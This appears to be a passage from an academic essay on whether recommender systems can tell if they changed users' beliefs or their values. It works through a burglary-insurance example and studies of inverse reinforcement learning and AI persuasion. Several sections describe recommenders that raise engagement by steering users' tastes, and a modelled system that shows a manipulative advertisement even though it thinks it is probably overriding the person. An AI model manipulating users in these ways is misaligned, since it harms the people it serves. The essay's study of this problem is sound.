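Choices also reveal only differences between scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that when companies train language models on ratings, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Likewise, a feed that made a user like every post a little more would not change her choices among posts. The platform could detect the shift only if she could also pick nothing, an option the simulated users did not have.

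Carroll and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, training on 7,500 and checking on the rest. They represented preferences as directions on a circle. Each user's next preferences followed a rule adapted from an economic theory by Bernheim and others, in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy. The network estimated preferences about as accurately as an exact inference method that was given this rule. Its estimates remained close when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong choice rule, but larger errors in that rule made them worse.

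Estimates of how a recommender would affect users were less accurate. The researchers compared an ordinary long-run recommender with one that they had penalised for moving users' tastes away from reference preferences. They scored both with the true simulated users and with the learned model:

| Recommender | Engagement, true | Engagement, estimated | Scored by initial tastes, true | Scored by initial tastes, estimated |
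|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.49 | 5.58 | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| Penalised | 5.28 | 5.42 | 6.21 | 5.57 |

The learned model correctly showed that the penalised recommender served users' initial tastes much better than the ordinary one. But it missed nearly all of the extra engagement that the ordinary recommender gained by steering people, and it made that recommender look less harmful than it was. A designer could use such a model to flag a harmful recommender, but the exact size of a path-specific score would be less reliable.

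The policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues requires estimating the preferences a particular user would have had under a different recommender. Carroll and colleagues tried to do this, and their network did somewhat worse at it than at their other tasks. One reason they give is that the network can recover a user's initial preferences from her history, but not the rest of her initial internal state.

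They also acknowledge that several distributions over preferences might predict exactly the same choices, so the correct one "might be unidentifiable". This caused no trouble in their experiments, and they credit the form they gave the network's output, a blend of bell-shaped curves around a circle. That form suited the simulated users, whose preferences were directions on a circle and who chose by a rule of the assumed kind. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover preferences when its assumptions about them are roughly right. With real users, researchers could check how well the method predicts choices. Poor predictions would be a sign that the choice rule was wrong, but even good predictions would not show that the inferred preferences were right, since other preferences might predict the same choices.

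Even a perfect estimate would capture only preferences, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a latent variable for a user's behaviour at a given moment. For the user who switched from the cooking clip to the election clip, it could show that the election clip's score had risen, but not whether her belief or values had changed.

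## Belief change and value change that produce the same behaviour

The viewer who switched from the cooking clip to the election clip made a single choice, and observing more choices may not show whether her beliefs or her values changed. This ambiguity can remain even when the platform knows exactly how often people would choose each option at every price.

### A message that doubles what protection is worth

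A householder is deciding whether to buy a year of burglary protection. She buys it with probability logistic(b·v − c), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and:

- b is her belief, the probability she gives to a burglary this year if she has no protection. It starts at 0.1.
- v is her value, how much she would mind a burglary. It starts at 20, in units of $100.
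- c is the price, which is 3, or $300.

Protection is worth b·v = 2 to her, or $200, so she buys with probability logistic(−1), or about 0.27. After she sees a message, the probability rises to logistic(1), or about 0.73, so protection must now be worth $400 to her. The message may have convinced her that a burglary is twice as likely, raising b to 0.2, or made her mind a burglary twice as much, raising v to 40.

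Suppose the platform has many householders exactly like her and can test any price:

| Price | Purchase rate before | After, if belief doubled | After, if value doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| $300 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| $400 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $500 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The last two columns agree at every price because b and v affect the purchase only through their product. The price tests do rule out one other explanation, that the message made her follow her tastes more consistently. If it had, she would respond more sharply to price after the message, but her log-odds of buying fall by 1 for each extra $100 both before and after it.

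### How much credit the message earns

Suppose the designer marks v as delicate state, leaves b robust, and takes sending no message as the default action. The reward is 1 for a purchase. The path-specific score is the purchase rate computed with the householder's new belief and her old value. If the message doubled b, the score is logistic(0.2 × 20 − 3), or 0.73, and the recommender gets credit for the whole increase. If the message doubled v, the score is logistic(0.1 × 20 − 3), or 0.27, the same as if the recommender had sent nothing.

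The message may also have changed both belief and value, multiplying b by 2^k and v by 2^(1−k). The product doubles for any k, and k is the share of the doubling that came through belief.

| k | b after | v after | Observed purchase rate | Credited purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 40 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 28.3 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Every k between 0 and 1 fits the data, so the identified set for the score is the whole interval from 0.27 to 0.73.

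Even this interval is valid only if the message lowered neither b nor v. A message that quadrupled b and halved v, perhaps by reporting a crime wave and adding that insurers now replace most stolen goods, would score 0.99. A message that halved b and quadrupled v would score 0.12, which is worse than sending nothing. If b can take any value up to 1, the identified set runs from about 0.05 to almost 1.

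The designer doesn't need to know b and v. If they had started at 0.2 and 10, every purchase rate and every credit in the two tables would be the same. But she doesn't know k, which can determine which action the recommender should take. Suppose the platform could instead make the purchase less of a nuisance, which is worth $100 to the householder and changes neither b nor v. The householder would then buy with probability 0.50. The message scores higher than 0.50 if k is above about 0.58, and lower otherwise.

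### Choices that affect later choices

Most of what a platform records is a sequence of choices, each of which affects what the user faces next. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that try to infer people's preferences from such sequences, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both describe a person by three things:

- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s
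- a belief p(s′ | s, a) about which state will follow
- a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which determines how much she cares about later rewards

The standard model uses the same choice rule as Carroll and colleagues, but applies it to an action's total value Q(s, a), which is its reward now plus the discounted value she expects afterwards. Her choices therefore reveal only differences in Q, and each difference combines reward, belief and discounting, just as b·v combined belief and value.

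With three states and two actions, a complete record of behaviour contains only three free numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each state. The model behind it has 19 unknowns: one discount factor, six rewards and 12 free transition probabilities (two for each of the six pairs of state and action, since the third follows from the other two). Rawat and Rust's formula gives 22 because it counts the parameters slightly differently. They also describe this as "more equations than unknowns", but there are more unknowns than equations.

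Even if the analyst knows the person's beliefs and discount factor, many rewards fit. Rawat and Rust give the whole family. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

where the sum is over the possible next states s′. Along any sequence of states, the h added at the end of one step cancels the h subtracted at the start of the next, after discounting. Only −h of the starting state is left, and that is the same whatever the person does, so her choices don't change.

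Suppose an alarm lasts forever once bought, and β is 0.9. Let h be 1 for people who own an alarm and 0 for everyone else. The new reward adds 0.9 to the act of buying and subtracts 0.1 in every later year of ownership. The later losses have a present value of 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, so they cancel the gain. Someone who enjoys buying the alarm and finds it slightly annoying ever after therefore behaves like someone who feels neither.

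If alarms break after one year, the annoyance amounts to only 0.09, and the person who enjoys buying will buy more often than the other. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that rewards in this family can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. The analyst can't tell from behaviour in the old conditions which prediction is right.

One member of the family sets the reward of each action to the log of the probability that the person takes it, and so reproduces any behaviour exactly. Under this reward, the expected value of every future state is zero, so her beliefs about the future and her discount factor do not affect the predicted choices. If rewards may take any form, the analyst can therefore keep her beliefs fixed and treat any change in behaviour as a change in reward. A change in belief alone cannot always explain the behaviour, because probabilities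 cannot exceed 1. If the householder had already put the chance of a burglary at 60%, a belief that doubled the worth of protection would have to put it at 120%.

Rawat and Rust warn that this all-purpose reward contains the person's expectations about the future as well as what she wants, so it is not her true reward. An analyst who mistook it for her values would conclude that her values had changed whenever her beliefs did.

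### Two assumptions that choose opposite ends

Economists usually separate beliefs from values by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The analyst can then estimate those probabilities from records of what happened and use them as the beliefs. In the burglary example, if one house in ten is burgled both before and after the message, b must have been 0.1 throughout. The message must then have changed v, and the credited purchase rate is 0.27.

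When the reward is known, the analyst can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite Anderson and others, who inferred what professional tennis players believed about their chances of winning with each direction of serve. They could assume that a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and they also restricted the form of the beliefs. The same approach to the householder would hold v at 20 and attribute the whole change to belief, giving a credited rate of 0.73. The two assumptions therefore give opposite ends of the identified set.

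Rational expectations is a poor assumption for people whom a platform may be misleading. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) points out that a wrong model of how the world responds to actions can distort the estimate of the reward, and that people's beliefs about the world may be wrong. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine studied demonstrators who acted almost optimally given a false model of the world, and so did badly in the real one. A standard algorithm learned the wrong rewards when it assumed the demonstrators' beliefs were true, but learned accurate rewards when the researchers gave it a model of those beliefs that they had estimated separately.

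Some predictions don't require separating belief from value. Rawat and Rust report that certain counterfactuals are identifiable even when reward, belief and discounting are not. For example, the purchase rate at $350 after the message depends only on b·v. The path-specific score can't be identified from b·v alone, because the designer has to combine the new b with the old v.

### Planners and rewards

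Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a broader result. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. They show that even complete knowledge of the behaviour does not determine the pair.

Observed behaviour alone does not show what a person wants, because any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Some of the simplest pairs of planner and reward function are absurd, such as a person who wants nothing and acts as she does regardless. And if a sensible pair fits, so does a pair of similar complexity in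 which the person wants the exact opposite and plans to get the opposite of what she wants. The analyst must therefore add normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational.

More observation can reduce some kinds of ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an experimenter who watches an optimal agent in many environments and chooses each one to reveal more about the agent's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this may fail for agents who are not optimal, since the planner could do anything in each new environment.

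Armstrong and Mindermann's split between planner and reward differs from the split between belief and value, because the planner contains a person's beliefs and everything else that turns her wants into actions. Suppose the householder buys with probability logistic(w·b·v − c), where w is the weight she gives to a risk compared with its probability, and w starts at 1. A vivid message could double w, so that she still says the chance of a burglary is 10% but acts as if it were 20%. This gives the same purchase rates again. Doubling b and doubling w both change the planner, and only doubling v changes the reward. But a designer worried about manipulation would probably want to treat b and w differently, since a message can double w without giving the householder any information. If the designer marks only v as delicate, the recommender gets full credit for exploiting the bias.

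The two results also need different assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity depends on allowing any planner, however strange. In the original burglary example, the ambiguity remains even though the analyst knows the exact formula that connects belief and value to purchases. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's own cases works the same way. Alice calls in a hand of poker instead of folding. She may want to win the money and think from the cards that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. Her wants are exact opposites in the two cases, and she is rational in both.

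They also apply their framework to manipulative advertising. Suppose a person behaves in one way normally and in another after an advertisement. Three descriptions fit:

- She still pursues what she wants, and after the advertisement she wants something different.
- She wants what she always wanted, but the advertisement has overridden her ability to act on it.
- The advertisement has overridden her ability to pursue what she wants, but by coincidence she does exactly what her new wants recommend.

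Only the second describes manipulation, but her behaviour is the same under all three. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a system can benefit from being unsure which is true. Suppose it gives a 10% chance to the description in which her wants have changed. Without the advertisement, she gets 10 units of what she originally wanted. With it, she gets 20 units if her wants have changed, and 9.5 by her original wants if they haven't. The expected value of showing the advertisement is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 10.55, so the system shows it, even though by its own estimate it is probably overriding her. The system can also choose which new wants to create, so it will look for ones that are easy to satisfy.

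### Learning that looks like a change of taste

People also form beliefs about their own tastes. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of a user who doesn't know how much she enjoys a kind of music until she tries it.

Suppose a listener can play a familiar song that is worth 1 to her, or a jazz track that she guesses is worth 0. Under the logistic rule, she plays jazz with probability 0.27. The recommender plays her some jazz, she discovers that it is worth 2 to her, and she then chooses it with probability 0.73. A second listener got nothing from jazz at first, but came to like it because the recommender kept playing it. Her choices change in the same way. If the designer marks taste as delicate state, the recommender should get full credit for the first listener, who discovered a taste she already had, and none for the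 second, whose taste it changed. The simulated users of Krueger and colleagues and of Carroll and colleagues all resembled the second listener.

Giles and Chan measured how badly an observer can misjudge an agent's reward function by ignoring the agent's learning. They simulated agents moving around a five-by-five grid, with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. An observer that assumed a learning agent's behaviour was already settled gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4% after 181 runs. The observer did worst on the earliest runs, when the agent was still learning, and improved as the agent's behaviour settled.

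Observers who modelled the learning did much better, even when they got its details wrong. For one type of learner, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% across most of the assumed values of a learning parameter. A learner can even reveal more than a settled agent. In one test, four reward functions came from the family of equivalent rewards described above, so a settled agent's choices could not show which was true. The observer could still tell them apart by watching a learner, because how an agent changes after an experience reveals what she thought of it. In the less noisy of two versions, the observer became nearly certain of the true reward.

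All of these results come from simulations in which the reward never changed. The observer was given this information and could therefore attribute every change in behaviour to learning. A designer who wants to know whether a recommender has changed someone's tastes cannot assume that the person's reward stayed fixed.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that choices do not determine the score has four premises:

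1. The path-specific score depends on how much of a message's effect came through belief and how much through value.
2. Many different divisions between belief and value predict the same choices.
3. The designer has no data except choices.
4. The designer cannot justify any assumption that would single out one division.

The designer decides whether the score depends on the division. If she marks both b and v as delicate, the credited purchase rate is 0.27 for every k, and the purchase data determine it. Farquhar and colleagues lean this way in one passage, suggesting that it may be unethical for a system to systematically influence people's beliefs as well as their preferences. But the system then gets no credit for a truthful warning about burglaries. The ambiguity affects only a designer who wants to reward the system for informing people but not for changing what they care about.

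For that designer, the ambiguity is as large as the message's effect. A weak message that makes protection worth 5% more raises the purchase rate from 0.27 to 0.29, and the credited rate can be anywhere in that range. The possible error is small in absolute terms when the message is weak, but the designer can never tell from choices which part of the increase to count.

Many divisions between belief and value predict the same purchases of protection at every price. They may not predict the same behaviour if people also make choices in which belief and value play different parts. According to *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018), rich choice data can identify beliefs, including mistaken ones, if a prize is worth the same to the person whichever event occurs. Protection against burglary doesn't meet this condition, because v measures how bad the event itself would be. *Identification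 of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) also recovers possibly incorrect beliefs from decisions, under a specific model of attention and a set of normalisations. Even then, an analyst who does not know the beliefs in advance can recover only certain features of one part of the utility.

Platforms have data besides choices, such as ratings and survey answers, and some of it can separate belief from value, though a rating may be just another choice. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies people who compare short recordings of behaviour. Most earlier work assumed that people prefer the recording with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the one with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible decisions. They prove that unlimited comparisons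 based on regret identify a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one, and that comparisons based on total reward do not guarantee this.

The proof assumes that people can recognise a good decision. Suppose the householder watches two recordings in which nobody suffers a burglary, and in one of them the occupant has paid $300 for protection. If she rates by total reward, she should prefer the other recording, because that occupant kept the money. If she rates by regret, she prefers the paying occupant when b·v is greater than 3, so her rating depends on the same product as her purchases. If the message has doubled b·v, her ratings will change too, and we can't tell from them whether b or v is responsible.

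The designer could get an answer by assuming rational expectations or fixed values, but the first rules out false beliefs and the second rules out changes in value, and those are the possibilities she wants to tell apart. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because each end of the identified set changes one number by a factor of two. Any assumption about how people turn beliefs and values into choices will also be somewhat wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that this is true of every realistic model of human behaviour, and that the practical question is how far a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward.

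The best reply is that the designer can judge from a message's content whether it changes beliefs or values, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. A report that burglaries in the street have doubled probably works mostly by changing beliefs, and a photograph of a child's ransacked bedroom probably works mostly by changing values. People make such judgements about each other all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that they share normative assumptions. But the photograph may also make a burglary seem more likely by making it easier to imagine, and the report may lead someone to care about a kind of loss she had never thought about.

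A designer who trusts her interpretation can still narrow the range of possible credited rates. If she assumes that at least 80% of the report's effect came through belief, the rate must be between 0.62 and 0.73, although the purchase data fit a 20% share equally well.

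## Data that can separate belief change from value change

Purchases show only the product of the householder's belief and her value, so a designer who learns how much one of them changed can work out how much the other changed. The message doubled the product, so if her belief rose from 10% to 15%, her value must have risen by a third, and the credited purchase rate is logistic(0.15 × 20 − 3), or 0.50. An optimist would argue that the designer lacks only one number and that economists and computer scientists have several ways to find it.

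### Offers with stated odds

The platform could fix the householder's belief and observe whether she buys. It could offer her a year's protection and tell her that the chance of a burglary that year is 10%. If she accepts that figure, she buys with probability logistic(0.1v − 3), whatever her own estimate was. This probability is 0.27 if the message doubled her belief and 0.73 if it doubled her value. If instead 60% of householders like her buy, v is about 34, so the message raised b only to about 0.117, and the credited purchase rate is 0.34.

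*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) explains why such offers reveal so much. In one example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may be having a heart attack. The best rule is to treat once the probability of a heart attack passes a threshold, which depends only on how bad it is to treat a healthy patient compared with missing a sick one. An observer who knows the probabilities can find the threshold by seeing where the doctor's decisions switch. If every case is clear-cut, no decision falls near the threshold, so the observer learns nothing about the doctor's preferences.

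Suppose the householder's choices had no random element. Before the message, she would buy whenever the stated risk was at least 15%. If the message doubled her value, she would buy at 7.5% or more. An offer at 10% would therefore distinguish a doubled value from an unchanged one, but offers at 5% and 20% would not.

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the decision maker knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, if a doctor used to treat patients only at a 30% risk of heart attack and now treats them at 20%, she may have come to mind missed heart attacks more, or she may now overestimate every risk by half. Laidlaw and Russell also recover the preferences of some imperfect decision makers, such as a doctor who ignores part of a patient's record, but these people pick the best rule from a limited set, and no message has misled them about the risks.

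In the burglary example, the householder may not believe the stated figure, which is meant to ensure that she and the designer have the same probability in mind. Experimenters who study gambling can use dice, which people trust, but the platform has no equivalent for burglaries and has to ask her to take its word. Suppose the message doubled her belief and also persuaded her that official figures miss most burglaries. She then ignores the stated 10% and acts on her own 20%, so 73% of householders like her buy. The designer concludes that the message doubled her value and credits a rate of 0.27, when the correct rate is 0.73. If she instead averages the stated figure with her own, half of such householders buy, and the designer calculates 0.42.

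A vivid photograph could mislead the designer even if householders accept the figure. If it doubled the weight they give to any risk, they would act on a stated 10% as if it were 20%, and 73% of them would buy. Stating the odds therefore does not let the designer tell whether the photograph made householders mind burglaries more or react more strongly to risk.

### Asking people what they believe

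Economists who study discrimination have the same problem. An employer who offers one group lower wages may dislike its members or may think them less productive, and many combinations of dislike and belief produce the same wage gap. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviews the research on discrimination that ten economics journals published between 1990 and 2018. Of the papers reviewed, 61.9% discussed whether tastes or beliefs were responsible, but only 6.7% allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis.

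In their own experiment, some participants acted as workers and answered a series of questions. Others acted as employers, who looked at 20 workers' profiles and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles gave details such as the worker's country, gender and age, but not their score. Employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, and less to women than to men.

In fact, Americans and Indians had scored equally well, and women had scored lower than men by much more than the wage gap suggested. An analyst who assumed rational expectations, meaning that employers' beliefs were accurate, would wrongly conclude that employers were prejudiced against Americans and against men. The researchers had also asked the employers what they believed, and found that they expected Americans to do much worse than Indians and women to do only slightly worse than men. These mistaken beliefs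 explained most of the apparent preference for Indians and a large part of the gender gap in wages.

An employer who dislikes a group may form a low opinion of it for that reason. To check for this, the researchers told employers how each group had performed and asked for offers to ten more workers. They reasoned that mistaken employers would adjust their offers, while those whose beliefs merely justified their dislike probably would not. The employers changed their offers significantly in the direction the correct figures implied. The test works only if employers believe the figures, just as they must believe the stated odds.

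Another method, described by Bohren and colleagues, is to give people more and more signals of the same kind, such as additional reviews of a worker. This relies less on trust in a single figure. As evidence accumulates, people's earlier beliefs matter less, and any gap that remains reflects their tastes. Similarly, the householder could see burglary reports from many of her neighbours. The method would fail if the message changed how she interpreted each report, for example by leading her to assume that most victims stay silent.

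Asking the householder directly is simpler, and her answers do not have to be accurate. Suppose she always reports twice the probability she acts on, so she says 20% before the message when she is acting on 10%. The designer will then estimate her original value at 10 instead of 20, but the two errors cancel when the designer multiplies this estimate by her later report. The credited purchase rate therefore depends only on the proportional change in her report. It is 0.50 if the reported risk rises by half and 0.73 if it doubles.

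The designer therefore only has to assume that the message did not change how the householder reports her beliefs. This assumption could still be false. For example, she might repeat the message's figure because it is fresh in her mind, while still acting on her old belief.

### Asking people what they would pay

The platform could instead measure value by asking how much she would pay to be spared a burglary that was otherwise certain to happen. Economists call such answers stated preferences, as opposed to the preferences people reveal by spending money. If she says $2,000 before the message and $3,000 after it, her value has risen by half. Since the purchase records show that the product of belief and value doubled, her belief must have risen by a third, and the credited rate is 0.42.

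Because the purchases cost her money, they show how much the message changed her behaviour, and the stated amounts show how to divide that change. A constant exaggeration cancels here too. But someone who has just seen a photograph of a ransacked bedroom may name a large sum to express sympathy, since she does not have to pay it. The designer would then mistake the sympathy for a change in value and give the message too little credit.

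### Reports and actions in AI persuasion experiments

Recent experiments on persuasion by AI suggest that what people report and what they do can respond to different things. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and behaviour, using five models and three kinds of conversation. The effects on attitudes did not track the effects on behaviour across the 15 conditions. Prompting the models to use information changed attitudes more than other prompts did, but it did not have a larger effect on actions.

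This is a warning for a designer who relies on reports, although an attitude towards a policy differs from a factual belief, such as one about the risk of burglary. If an informative message changes what people say but has little effect on what they do, the reported change is a poor guide to the belief behind a purchase.

The timing of measurements also matters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on British adults' attitudes remained a month later. If a platform asked the householder about burglaries right after the message but looked at her purchases a month later, her state of mind might have changed in between.

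Other experiments examine trust in the source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with the consensus among economists. Before the conversation, some of them read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The chatbot persuaded people less when they thought it was biased.

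A designer could use such a warning to find out how a message works. If the message works by making people believe a claim, discrediting its source should weaken its effect. An upsetting photograph might work almost as well with the warning as without it. But a warning may also make people stop paying attention, which would weaken any message, so the design assumes that people read the message equally carefully whether or not they see the warning.

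The experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) measured participants' general trust in AI before and after a conversation, separately from the belief or attitude the AI was trying to change. A platform could measure trust in its stated odds the same way. These experiments do not seem to have measured a factual belief and the attitude that depends on it as separate outcomes of the same conversation. To do so, a designer would ask each householder how likely a burglary is and how bad one would be, then record whether she buys.

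### Choosing between recordings

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a model of how a person compares short recordings of what an agent did and what happened next. In this model, she scores each recording by adding the rewards in it to the value she expects to follow from the point where it ends. Her beliefs about the world affect only the expected value.

A person's choices between recordings of a robot can separate her beliefs from her goals. Suppose she wants the robot to reach treasure quickly, and she wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the left edge of the map reappears on the right, near the treasure. She will like recordings that end at the left edge, because she expects the robot to reach the treasure soon. She will not like recordings in which the robot goes to the left edge and comes back, because nothing good happened there. An analyst who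 sees both kinds of choice can conclude that she expects reaching the edge to lead to something good but does not value being there.

Knox and colleagues' model, in which people prefer the recording with less regret, leads to the wrong conclusion in this example. An analyst who uses it and assumes that the person's beliefs are correct will infer that she wants the robot at the left edge for its own sake.

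Marklund and Van Roy prove that their method recovers a person's goals under two assumptions. First, some reward function represents her preferences over complete futures. Second, she ranks recordings as she would rank the complete futures that she imagines, perhaps wrongly, would follow them, and in those futures the starting point does not matter in the long run.

The test used two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, but one thought the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both, and needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both recordings in a pair ended in the same place, because the expected future then cancels out. The simulated people followed the assumed scoring rule exactly, so the test shows that the method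 works if people judge recordings this way, but it doesn't show whether real people do.

Pairs of recordings that end in the same state work well in the householder example. In one recording, an occupant pays $2,000 for protection and has no burglary. In the other, the occupant pays nothing, is burgled, and is back to normal by the end. If the householder's value is 20, she picks each recording half the time. If the message raised it to 40, she nearly always picks the first, and she picks each half the time only if the payment rises to $4,000.

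The recordings show what happened, so the comparison involves no probabilities, and neither distrust of stated odds nor a stronger reaction to risk can distort the result. This is probably the optimist's best design, but it makes three assumptions. First, the householder must judge the recordings by their outcomes. If she judges how sensible the occupants' decisions were, her choices again depend on the product of belief and value. Second, she must mind a stranger's recorded burglary in proportion to how much she would mind her own. Third, the recording must include everything she minds about the burglary, and it may not show, for example, that the occupant slept badly for months.

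### Watching people in more than one environment

How people behave in different circumstances can also reveal what they want, without asking them. The two alarm buyers in the earlier example had different rewards and behaved alike only because their alarms lasted forever. Rawat and Rust cite a general result by Cao and others that observing someone in two environments identifies her rewards up to a constant, if the environments respond to her actions in sufficiently different ways.

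The result requires that the householder's rewards are the same in both environments and that the analyst knows how she thinks each one works. If the message convinced her of something false about her own street, that belief need not affect what she buys after she moves, and her purchases in the new street will reveal her value. If the message instead taught her to double every risk, she will keep doing so after she moves. She will treat a 5% risk in one street as 10% and a 10% risk in the other as 20%, so her purchases in both streets will look as if her value had doubled.

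Moving house may also change how much she minds burglaries, for example because she now lives alone. The designer would then wrongly attribute that change to the message.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Another approach infers beliefs and preferences jointly from a detailed record of behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models a person walking through a small neighbourhood to eat at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a doughnut shop. The model gives the person a liking for each place, beliefs about which places are open, some randomness in their choices and, in some cases, a tendency to overvalue immediate pleasures. Given one or more walks, it calculates how probable each combination of these factors is.

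Suppose the person takes a long route to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. She may be avoiding the doughnuts on the shorter route because she knows she would give in. Or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The second explanation requires her to both want noodles and think the shop is open, so the model raises the joint probability of that desire and that belief. If she knew the shop was closed, her walk gives little evidence about whether she likes noodles.

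When 31 people explained one walk and 40 explained another, their three most common types of explanation were also the three the model rated most likely. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above problems of self-control for both the people and the model.

In another test, 50 people saw three walks by the same person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, and 54% of the people said that she did. A version of the model that left out self-control problems inferred that she preferred doughnuts, since she chose them more often.

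The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper gives the judges' figure a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split. The share of people who give an answer also differs from one model's confidence in that answer. More importantly, the walks were invented, so nobody knows what the walker preferred, and the comparison shows only that the model makes assumptions similar to ours. Evans and colleagues call finding an alternative to human judgement a priority.

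The model's answers also depend on its prior, the probabilities it assigns before it is given any walks. When the researchers made very random behaviour less likely in the prior, the 0.59 figure rose. For the burglary purchases, the split between belief and value would depend entirely on the prior. An analyst who started by treating every division of the doubling between the two as equally likely would calculate an average credited rate of about 0.47, and a million more purchases would not change that figure.

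Longer records can do better because mistakes and tastes affect later behavior differently. Someone who walked to the noodle shop by mistake should not go back the next day, while someone who likes the long route may. This assumes that people learn from what they see and that their tastes stay the same while they learn.

### Testing the assumptions

Each design needs a bridging assumption, which links something the designer can measure to the belief or value that guided the purchase. The purchase data alone allow any credited rate from 0.27 to 0.73, and a bridging assumption narrows that range to a single rate. Some of these assumptions have consequences that a designer can check.

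To test whether people trust stated odds, the platform can offer protection against a stated risk of zero. A householder who accepts the figure buys with probability 0.05, however much she minds burglaries. One who ignores it and acts on her own estimate of 20% buys with probability 0.73, and one who averages the two figures buys with probability 0.27. If people discount every stated figure equally, the designer could use these rates to correct the results at a stated risk of 10%. They may not, since a risk of zero is probably the hardest figure to believe. Even a purchase rate of exactly 0.05 would not rule out a message that doubled the weight she gives to risk, because that weight has no effect when the risk is zero.

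The designer can check the householder's reports against her purchases. If her reported belief rises by half and the amount she says she would pay to avoid a certain burglary rises by a tenth, the reports account for a factor of 1.65. If her purchases show a factor of 2, at least one report is misleading or the formula that connects them to purchases is wrong. Even if the factors match, errors may offset each other. Someone whose value doubled could justify her new behaviour by reporting that the risk has doubled and that she minds burglaries no more than before. Her reports would fit her purchases, and the designer would credit 0.73 instead of 0.27.

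The designer can show recordings of two occupants who made the same decisions but had different luck. Someone who judges outcomes will prefer the occupant who escaped the burglary, while someone who judges decisions will be indifferent. The designer can also estimate the rewards from two environments and test the resulting prediction in a third. A wrong prediction would show that beliefs or values had changed between environments, but not which. A correct one would not rule out a message that taught people to double every risk.

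All the designs that estimate value in one setting and apply it in another assume that value is the same in both. The designer can test this assumption in part by asking the same question at different times, in different places and with different wording. She cannot test it at the moment of purchase, because she observes only which product the householder buys, and asking a question then might change what the householder does.

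Agreement between designs is better evidence than success on any one test, because stated odds, reports and recordings can go wrong for different reasons. If all three give a credited rate near 0.50, a single mistake is less likely to explain the result.

The designer also needs these assumptions to hold quite precisely. Suppose the householder's reported belief rises by half, and the designer is confident that the belief she acts on changes by an amount within a factor of 1.2 of that. The credited rate could then be between 0.38 and 0.65, a range more than half as wide as the original. The alternative action, which made buying protection less of a nuisance, scored 0.50, so the designer still could not say which of the two the recommender should choose.

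## Whether there is a separate preference variable to find

Stated odds, surveys and recordings can measure a householder's belief and her value only if she holds the two separately. If she doesn't, no amount of data will separate them, and the preference node will represent a decision by whoever drew the graph. The four main reasons to doubt that the node corresponds to anything come from decision theory, philosophy and psychology.

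### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

People have an instrumental preference for something when they want it because of what it leads to, and a final preference when they want it for its own sake. Most everyday preferences are instrumental, and they change when people learn what causes what. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) gives the example of a woman who wants a pill more when she has a headache, because she thinks it relieves headaches. If she found out that the pill did nothing, a headache would no longer make her want it, and Vassend argues that it shouldn't.

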